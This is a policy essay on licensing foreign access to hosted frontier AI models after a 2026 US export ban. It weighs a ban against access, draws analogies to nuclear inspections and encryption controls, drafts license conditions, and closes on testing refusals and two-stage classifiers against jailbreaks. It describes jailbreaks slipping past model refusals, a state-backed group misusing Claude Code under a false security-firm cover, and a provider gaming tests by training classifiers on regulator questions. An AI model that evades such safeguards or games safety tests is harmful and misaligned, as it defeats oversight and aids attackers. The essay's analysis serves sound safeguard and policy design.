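A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability if the leading models have just improved a lot. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the company released its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a model receives a known flaw and must write a complete exploit for it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind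 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). So in the summer of 2026, foreign availability was a good argument against restricting the kind of help the Amazon researchers obtained, but a poor one against restricting the full abilities of Mythos 5.

Such answers can go out of date quickly, because BIS's four months for a decision are as long as the shortest lag that UK AISI measured. A finding could be out of date on the day the Secretary signs it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. With that lag, an open-weight model would match the model behind Fable 5 around the turn of the year. In July, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said in TaiwanPlus' *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* that she expected open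 models to reach the level of Mythos in nine months to a year. A regulator would do well to put an expiry date on each finding and to repeat the test whenever a major open model appears.

The answer could also change in the other direction. Lawfare noted reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. These controls might slow the arrival of better models, but they would not remove the copies already in circulation.

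### The case for a ban

The best argument for a ban starts from the fact that testing cannot show whether safeguards will stop new attackers or new methods. When skilled people attack a safeguard for weeks and fail, the regulator learns only that those people failed with the methods they thought of. Fable 5's safeguards had held up in its bug bounty before a request to fix some code got past them. Any estimate of the share of attackers who will defeat the safeguards, such as the 2% above, is about people the testers have never met, using techniques the testers may never have seen.

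A ban also fails less dangerously than safeguards do. Each attacker evading a ban needs an account, and one attacker's front company does little to help the next, although a single reseller can serve many customers. Safeguards are much the same for every ordinary user of a hosted model, so one way of bypassing them can work for everyone at once.

If safeguards fail, they can also allow harm that nobody can undo. The US government lifted its ban after 18 days, and foreign users regained access to Fable 5, whatever damage the ban had done. But an exploit or instructions for making a pathogen can't be recalled once they have left the provider's servers. Because a ban is easier to reverse than such a leak, it can be right to wait even if the safeguards will probably hold. This supports a short ban while testers finish their work better than it supports a long one, whose benefit falls as open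 models catch up.

Access to American models may help foreign developers catch up. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, a license that admits more foreign customers also creates more opportunities to copy abilities through distillation, and the copies lack the provider's safeguards. How much a ban would slow distillation is uncertain, since Anthropic already prohibited access from within China.

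### The case for access

Two days after the June order, security professionals published an open letter led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and signed by people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. The signers argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). They conceded that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good, and said Chinese models were only months behind (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, 2026). They wanted the government to commit to an open and scientific process for judging such risks.

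Two of these claims are in tension. If other models can do the same work, attackers gain little from Fable 5, but defenders also lose little when it becomes unavailable. One possible reply is that a somewhat better model is worth more to defenders, who have to find every flaw, than to attackers, who need only one.

A stronger reply is that a ban takes preparation time away from foreign defenders. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period of preparation, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something as good without safeguards. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also refers to "a limited window". Without access to the best closed models, foreign defenders have to wait for an open model, which attackers get on the same day. Companies everywhere use the same software,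 so a flaw that a maintainer in Berlin fails to find also leaves American systems vulnerable.

After the June order, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", according to the transatlantic think tank CEPA. Lutnick offered a partial remedy at the G7 summit that month: privileged access for "trusted partners". But CEPA points out that Washington could withdraw that privilege at will, so it might not reassure anybody. The R Street Institute calls the original order an effective advertisement for other countries to build their own AI or find other partners, and objects above all to the lack of published criteria. On that reasoning, a ban under known rules would still damage trust, but less than the June order did.

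Customers could move to other suppliers, but it is less certain that they would. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that while Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2 was the best model available on one popular ranking for web development, and it cost about a fifth as much to run as GPT-5.5. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But downloads don't show how many customers American companies lost, and the House Homeland Security Committee attributes the popularity of Chinese models to their price, near-frontier performance and ease of adaptation. Fear of an American cutoff may also have contributed, but the figures do not separate its effect.

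Advocates of access also have an answer to the point about unknown jailbreaks. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026), a policy researcher at Berkeley, argues that no security system is perfect and that demanding perfect technical control may be incompatible with having any useful frontier model. Reddie would combine technical safeguards with monitoring, user vetting and government oversight to make misuse more expensive rather than impossible. This approach is persuasive against criminals, who can run out of money, but less so against a state, or against a kind of harm that a government cannot tolerate even once.

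How strong the safeguards must be depends heavily on how much harm an attacker could do. In the example of a hundred attackers, the license gives 30 more of them access than the ban does. If foreign access is worth $300 million a year and each successful attacker does $100 million of damage, the license is worthwhile as long as fewer than 10% of attackers defeat the safeguards (30 × 10% × $100 million = $300 million). If each does $10 billion of damage, the limit falls to 0.1%. Over a year with one bad week, the safeguards in the example let through about 4% of attackers, which is within the 10% limit but forty times the 0.1% limit. A regulator could reasonably license a model's help with routine hacking tasks and still refuse to rely on the same quality of safeguard for help with pathogens.

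The benefit of allowing foreign access is almost as hard to estimate as the harm, because nobody has a measure of what an ally's trust is worth. Stricter safeguards also reduce the benefit, since they block more legitimate work.

### Nuclear inspectors and a stated standard

Reddie asks how much imperfection is acceptable but leaves the question open. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons, had to answer a similar question in the 1970s. Its inspections, which the nuclear field also calls safeguards, were supposed to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time and to deter it through the risk of detection. An advisory group proposed numbers for these phrases in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The group defined goals for the significant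 quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a country would need to make one bomb. For plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms. The detection time depends on how long the country would need to turn the material into a weapon, since an alarm after that would be little use. A regulator could write a standard for hosted models in the same form, with a threshold amount and a time limit for detection.

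| Nuclear goal | Counterpart for a hosted model | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Help with a serious attack that no open model can give | One working break-in to a well-defended network |
| Detection time | Time in which the provider must notice and stop it | 24 hours |
| Detection probability | Share of staged attacks that the provider catches in that time | 90% |
| False alarm probability | Share of legitimate users whom the safeguards wrongly block | 1% |

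With numbers like these, a provider could work out before a launch whether its model was likely to pass, and Congress could ask whether the government had applied the numbers equally to every company. The numbers don't have to be exact to be useful. The IAEA accepted its own figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

Misuse of an AI model cannot be measured the way diversion of nuclear material can. A nuclear inspector can take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. If 8 kilograms of plutonium have been diverted, the stock will be short by that amount. Nothing goes missing when a model gives a dangerous answer. As the R Street Institute observes, a model offered as a cloud service has no physical inventory, no storage facility and no site to visit.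 The provider can count requests in its logs, but the count doesn't measure danger, because one short answer may complete an attack, a thousand long ones may be ordinary debugging, and the same answer can serve an attacker or a defender. A regulator therefore has to estimate the detection probability from staged attacks, which can include only the methods that the people staging them thought of.

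Cheating was possible even with material that could be counted. In the declassified US diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider cites the opinion of Canada's nuclear regulator in 1972 that someone could easily divert enough material for a first bomb and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed a different weakness. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) relates that Canada had supplied a research reactor called CIRUS and the United States the heavy water to run it, and that India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the spent fuel and exploded it in what it called a peaceful nuclear device. According to the National Security Archive, India had already insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives, and its agreement with Canada contained only minimal safeguards. Washington told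 India that it did not accept that reading of the promise about the heavy water in 1970, when the reactor had been running for ten years.

The promise failed because the parties did not agree on what it meant and the suppliers had no good way to enforce their interpretation. A license that allows "defensive security work" could fail for the same reasons. The Chinese state-backed group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty organizations in 2025 had posed as a cybersecurity firm doing authorized tests, and many of its requests would have looked the same coming from a real firm.

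The United States responded to India's test with a law that required full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all the buyer's nuclear material, as a condition of supply. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (Leventhal, 2005) traces both this law and the later international norm to the CIRUS affair. They came too late to affect CIRUS, which India kept running until 2010. A provider of hosted access is better placed than Canada was, because it can cut off a customer on the day it discovers deception.

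## Finding legal authority and writing the license conditions

India and its suppliers quarreled over the meaning of "peaceful purposes" after the reactor was running. A regulator that licenses a hosted model can reduce the risk of a similar dispute by writing precise conditions, but it first needs a law that allows it to impose them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress and BIS had designed for goods, software and technical documents. US law is unsettled on whether a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model and reads the reply has received an export.

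### Weights, service and answers

Much depends on what exactly the government is trying to control.

| Object of control | Effect on a hosted model | Fit with existing export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Keeps copies from leaving the provider, and restricts foreign employees who handle them | Good, though no rule in force lists them |
| The running service | Cuts off foreign customers | Poor |
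| Individual answers | Makes the provider withhold certain information from certain people | Good on paper, very hard to apply |

Rozenshtein regards the weights as the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary foreign customers. It would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers who have to repair the safeguards.

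The June order was aimed at the running service, but BIS has previously taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on the BIS website at the end of June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, but the bill was still pending when Lutnick signed the order. The bill suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

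Answers are different because they clearly do reach the user. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build such an item could meet that definition.

### The June order and the meaning of "release"

An is-informed letter takes effect at once and skips the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Those letters typically concerned particular buyers and often preceded a public rule. The order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

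According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners regardless of country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It is hard to see how the regulation covers people in other countries, such as a programmer in Toronto.

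It is also unclear whether anything was exported. The letter covered "sending or taking" the model out of the United States, but a hosted model doesn't move when someone abroad uses it. The letter also covered "release" of the model to foreign nationals, a term from the deemed-export rule for technology and source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

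Commerce could reply that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as a copy, since a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

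This comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion applies to them. It helps less with users abroad, because sending object code to another country can still be an ordinary export. But to rely on that rule, Commerce would have to show that something controlled had left the country. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it better justifies limiting each customer's queries than cutting everyone off.

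The government's best argument is that some of Fable 5's answers would contain controlled technology and that its safeguards cannot be relied on to stop them, so the only sure way to prevent unlicensed exports is to stop the service. As Rozenshtein points out, the case for a blanket ban would then depend on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help anyone make. Answers that nobody has requested yet are also, at most, potential access. These objections are strong against the June letter, but they would be weaker against a published rule that listed the dangerous categories of answer and explained why filters could not contain them.

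Anthropic might have had its own defense, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. But that defense is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 without having a copy of it.

Sanctions law may fit hosted access better than export law does, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

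No court has settled these questions. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes. Legion also raised the exemption for informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling since. A court may well find nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that the dispute continues because Commerce has kept the option of reimposing the controls.

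A license on this legal footing would be fragile, because a provider that disliked a condition could challenge the whole scheme. Congress could fix this by giving BIS explicit power over hosted access to models above a stated level of ability. If Congress doesn't act, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on its main list. That would at least tell every company where the threshold is, but it would not settle whether access is an export.

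### When a model's answer is a controlled export

Even if Congress never acts, export law may already apply to providers because of what their models write. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the existing rules cover information based on its content, regardless of who or what produced it. Plans for a missile guidance system are just as dangerous when a chatbot writes them as when someone leaks them. The article covers both the BIS regulations and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, under which the State Department controls technical data about weapons.

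The Law Reform Institute tested whether this is a practical problem. It asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment, working with an expert who had previously classified such equipment for the State Department. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks, which shows that a provider could be breaking the law with no attacker involved. They didn't build anything from the answers, so the test does not show that the information was correct.

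Both sets of regulations exempt public information, but the exemption may not cover a model's answers, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The arms regulations recognize only certain channels of publication, such as libraries and bookstores, and an answer written for one person is not a publication just because anyone may use the model.

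If a model's answer is an export, the foreign user is the recipient, so someone else must be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that built the model, runs it and decides who may use it. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the exporter is liable even if it was careful and meant no harm. A user's jailbreak would not automatically relieve the provider of responsibility.

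No provider could meet that duty in full. Suppose a provider answers 100 million requests a day, and one answer in a million would contain controlled information. That makes 100 such answers a day. Even a filter that catches 99% of them would let one through each day, so the provider would commit about 365 violations a year. If the same filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, it would turn away about a million a day to prevent 99 violations.

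Real filtering is harder than this, because the same answer can be lawful for one person and illegal for another. A Canadian in Canada may be free to receive information that a South African in the United States would need a license to receive and a Russian in Russia could not receive at all. Experts can spend hours deciding whether a single document is controlled, but a model would have to decide in seconds, and users can lie about their location and identity. The provider could refuse whole subjects instead, but the controls cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields, so researchers and ordinary companies would lose a lot of useful help.

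Strict liability saves the government from having to prove carelessness and gives companies a reason to spend money on prevention. But if every answer that gets past the filter is a violation, no matter how good the filter is, a provider gets little credit for improving it. The provider may even prefer not to search its own logs, since each violation it found would be evidence against it, and that is a problem for a regulator who depends on those logs.

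Just Security proposes requirements graded by sensitivity, with strict expectations for the most dangerous technologies and looser ones for the many goods with both civilian and military uses. The government would also consider whether foreign models give the same help. This grading fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the tolerable failure rate fell as the damage from each successful attack rose. A license should require the provider to keep its safeguards working at a tested level for each grade. The provider would violate the license if it let performance drop below that level, hid a failure or failed to repair one, but not merely because one answer got past the safeguards. The license would have to expressly authorize the export of such answers, because export liability would otherwise still apply to them.

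### What the existing schemes control

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control the weights of advanced models, but it did not cover hosted access. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it, and in either case the rule cannot be the basis for a license today.

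Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, has a different purpose. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help select those partners.

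This section of the order covers what a model can do and who sees it early. It sets no standard for safeguards and no rule on foreign customers. It also states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics contrast this with what Commerce did to Anthropic less than two weeks later. The policies clearly differ, but the disclaimer legally applies only to its own section, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws.

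The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. Instead, the White House briefed selected companies on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Uninvited companies and allied governments had to guess what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). One detail did come out, which is that the vetting plan will exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

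The framework had not been published by September 10, when CBS News reported on it, or by October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign customers therefore cannot find out whether the framework affects their access.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the opposite concern, that companies are afraid to decline. Two weeks after the block on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval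 of a broad release. Axios reports that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

If officials can in practice hold back a release, the scheme has the force of a license without its protections. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, fears that a president could secretly favor friendly companies or give one political party early access. It accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but it wants Congress to make that power temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Amodei had asked for something similar in an essay published shortly before the June order. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

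In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company might need permission to install a restricted model on a customer's servers in Singapore, but not to answer the same customer's requests from servers in China. This line is clearer than the one the US Commerce Department drew in June, and it falls where the provider loses technical control. But it would not address misuse through the interface, which was the whole concern in the Fable 5 case.

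### Anthropic's promises, read as conditions

The closest thing to a conditional license so far is the bargain that ended the June block. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments in Lutnick's June 30 letter. Anthropic was to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list the same day. Some of these promises would be much easier for an inspector to check than others.

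| Promise | What an inspector could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Very little | Any measure of success |
| Work with the government on release standards | Whether meetings took place | A duty to follow the resulting standards |
| Report malicious activity | The company's reports against its logs | A definition and a deadline |
| Give officials early access to models and their safeguards | The date of access against the date of release | A minimum period |
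| Notify officials of significant jailbreaks | The time between discovery and notice | Meanings for "significant" and "quickly" |
| Share new safeguards for independent testing | Whether testers received the version in use | A pass mark |
| Supply computing power for government research | The amount delivered | The amount promised |

Early access would be among Anthropic's most useful promises if the company specified how many days it would give. The promise also covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic does not say who decides which models qualify. A modest upgrade could fall outside the promise and still be more dangerous than Fable 5.

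Anthropic also said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. An inspector could easily test the monitoring by submitting a jailbreak at 3 a.m. and timing the reply.

The 99% block rate is a test result and does not appear in Anthropic's list of commitments. When Anthropic reported it, the company also said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false positives. If a later version blocked 90% of the same attempts, Anthropic might not have broken any publicly known promise. The full terms may be stricter, but Spencer Fane writes that they remain undisclosed.

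Commerce may reconsider and reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Licenses normally allow this when a company breaks its commitments, but the "circumstances" ground has almost no limits. Circumstances can change because of a rival's new model, a diplomatic quarrel or a different Commerce Secretary. Spencer Fane finds no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, which is different from keeping its classifiers working well.

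Commerce wrote the letter to end a crisis, when two important models were offline and every day of delay was expensive. Vague promises were quick to agree on, and nobody knew how a precise set would work. These reasons for accepting vague promises get weaker with time.

### A model license

The following draft shows what a more precise license could look like. It uses the illustrative numbers from the nuclear comparison, and a regulator would have to adjust them to how dangerous each model is.

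| Subject | Condition | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The license covers hosted access to one named model with a listed set of safeguards. It does not allow the provider to send weights abroad. | A filed digital fingerprint of the model and its safeguard settings, which inspectors compare with the running system |
| Tested performance | The provider catches at least 90% of staged attacks within 24 hours and wrongly blocks at most 1% of legitimate users. For help with mass-casualty weapons, the safeguards stop at least 99.9%. | Full results, including failures, from testers whom the regulator chooses |
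| Customer checks | The provider verifies identity, ownership and purpose before it loosens any safeguard for a customer. | A random sample of customer files, and test applications with false details |
| Fine-tuning | No foreign customer uses a further-trained version until that version has passed the same tests as the original. | A register of all such versions, with a test result for each |
| Logs | The provider keeps requests, answers and safeguard decisions for at least 30 days, and for a year if an account raised an alarm. | Retrieval of test requests that inspectors sent earlier without warning |
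| Incident reports | The provider reports within 24 hours any jailbreak that unlocks help no open model gives. | Time stamps in internal records and in outside researchers' submissions |
| Retesting | Testers repeat the tests every three months and before the provider loosens a safeguard. | The provider's record of changes, compared with the dates of the tests |
| Revocation | The regulator can suspend the license at once for a listed failure. It gives written reasons, and the suspension ends after 30 days unless an independent panel extends it. | The dated notice and the panel's decision, plus a yearly drill in which the provider suspends foreign accounts only |

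The events of June are the reason for the drill. A regulator will hesitate to revoke a license if the only way to do so is to shut down the model for Americans as well. For the same reason, the scope has to define a foreign user in terms the provider can apply. Nationality failed as a test in June, so the license could instead use the country where the provider has verified that the account holder lives or is incorporated. That would treat a Canadian engineer at a Seattle company as a domestic user. Some officials would dislike this, but providers can't follow a rule based on nationality.

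The provider's foreign employees need separate terms because they may work with models before any safeguards are in place. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use for controlled research. These plans combine staff screening, access limits, training, records of use and regular audits, all of which an inspector can check.

A provider could try to satisfy the performance condition by training its classifiers on the regulator's test questions, so the questions should stay secret and change often. The pass mark should be public. Executive Order 14409 lets officials classify both the benchmarks and the threshold. Classifying a benchmark makes sense when it contains working attacks, but there is much less reason to classify the threshold. A company building a model needs to know whether it is likely to be covered, and a number such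 as 90% gives an attacker little help.

The reporting condition will work only if providers lose little by reporting honestly. A provider should lose its license for concealing a jailbreak, but not for one that it reports within a day and repairs. The regulator also needs to define "defensive" use wherever the license allows it. The draft could, for instance, let a vetted customer test only systems that it owns or has written permission to attack, and require the customer to keep that permission on file. This would not stop every customer from lying, but it would help the parties avoid a dispute over what the term covers, like the one over India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion.

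Some officials will find the revocation terms too restrictive, because the list covers only failures that somebody foresaw and the next danger may not be among them. The draft could add an emergency ground for serious harm that the list doesn't mention, subject to the same written reasons and 30-day limit. The government could then act as quickly as it did in June, but it would have to explain its action within a month. Customers deserve notice too. Spencer Fane points out that the businesses that relied on Fable 5 had no say in the June negotiations and received no warning from the government, and it advises companies to address the risk of another shutdown in their contracts.

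### When customers refuse the condition

A license can be precise and easy to inspect and still fail because customers won't accept the product it requires. This happened with US export licenses for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In November 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's export rules. From January 1997, companies could export products with 56-bit keys, which were stronger than the rules had generally allowed before, if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Key recovery lets a third party obtain a customer's key so that police or intelligence agencies with legal authority can read the data.

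On paper, this conditional license was well designed. A company filed a plan with milestones, received permission for six months, and had to show progress before it could renew. Officials could check each step, but they could not create demand for the product. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, had little reason to buy a product designed to let American agencies obtain its keys. There were also technical objections. Abelson and colleagues (1997), a group of prominent cryptographers and computer scientists, warned in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that such systems would be expensive and would create new targets for thieves.

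Customers could also buy encryption from foreign suppliers. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Clinton's order had declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and it had excluded the usual foreign availability procedure. That removed a legal obstacle, but the foreign products were still on sale.

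In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that the permitted 56-bit encryption was no longer secure by cracking a key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. At the end of that year, Commerce stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit exports. In January 2000 it allowed exports of encryption of any strength to most non-government customers, generally after a one-time technical review and with some reporting afterwards.

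So the government dropped only the condition that made the product worse for the buyer. It kept the review and reporting, which fell on the seller and which most buyers would never notice. Most of the conditions in the model license also fall on the seller. A customer in Frankfurt won't mind that testers attack the classifiers every three months or that the provider files a fingerprint of its software.

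The logging requirement is the license condition most likely to fail as key recovery did. The logs contain customers' source code, business plans and private questions, and a foreign company may not want American inspectors to read them. Anthropic had already reported that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days caused real problems with customers, even with no government inspector involved. The regulator can reduce this concern by checking the logging system mainly with its own planted requests, and by opening a real customer's records only after a specific alarm and under a legal order.

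The comparison is imperfect in ways that favor the AI license. Key recovery weakened the protection customers were paying for, while a good classifier doesn't interfere with most customers' work. Foreign substitutes for strong encryption were also already on the market, whereas in the summer of 2026 the best open models were still months behind the leading American ones at hacking. A customer who needs the best model may put up with identity checks and some false positives until open models catch up. Once an open model can do the same work, the customer can avoid all the license conditions by downloading it, and the regulator should then drop the conditions that no longer prevent any harm.

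## Testing refusals and classifiers against jailbreaks

The draft license requires the provider to catch at least a set share of staged attacks and wrongly block no more than a set share of legitimate users. A provider can easily meet either requirement by doing worse on the other, so a regulator has to measure both on the same version of the system, with the same settings.

### Where the blocking threshold sits

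Refusal training and classifiers work well together because they fail in different ways. An attacker talks directly to the model and can try to persuade it not to refuse. A classifier runs separately, so an attacker who succeeds still has to get past it. Anthropic relied on this distinction when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, telling SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model past its refusals, which left the classifiers working. In its view, a true jailbreak would also have to get past the core safeguards and give real help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

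If the two safeguards failed independently, their failure rates would multiply. For example, if the model failed to refuse 10% of attacks and the classifier missed 1%, only 0.1% would get past both. But some attacks that get past one safeguard will also tend to get past the other, so the true share is probably between 0.1% and 1%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds such a classifier in two stages. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a small language model reads the request and the answer together and produces a second score. The system averages the two scores and blocks the exchange if the average is above a threshold. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system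 ultimately flagged 0.05%. The probe and the small model did better together than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the same two-stage design for cybersecurity.

The provider has to choose the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. If 100 of 10,000 requests about cybersecurity are harmful, a high threshold might block 90 of the harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. A lower threshold might block 99 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would therefore stop nine more harmful requests but also block 950 more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given classifier, the provider has to accept more of one to get less of the other.

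Anthropic deliberately chooses the lower threshold to create a "safety margin." The margin limits what a weak jailbreak can unlock and also catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

### Four categories of request

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that its classifiers are meant to distinguish. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can use the answer.

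| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
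| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analyzing logs, training staff | Allow, and treat any block as a false positive |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things in the top row, but it thinks attackers gain far more from them. The second row covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how they did it. Whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't detect either.

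The two middle rows are the hardest to tell apart. A request to find flaws in a program falls in one row or the other depending on whether other models could find the same flaws. The classifier would have to decide this before anyone knows what the flaws are. The answer also changes over time, because each new open model increases the number of flaws that other models can find.

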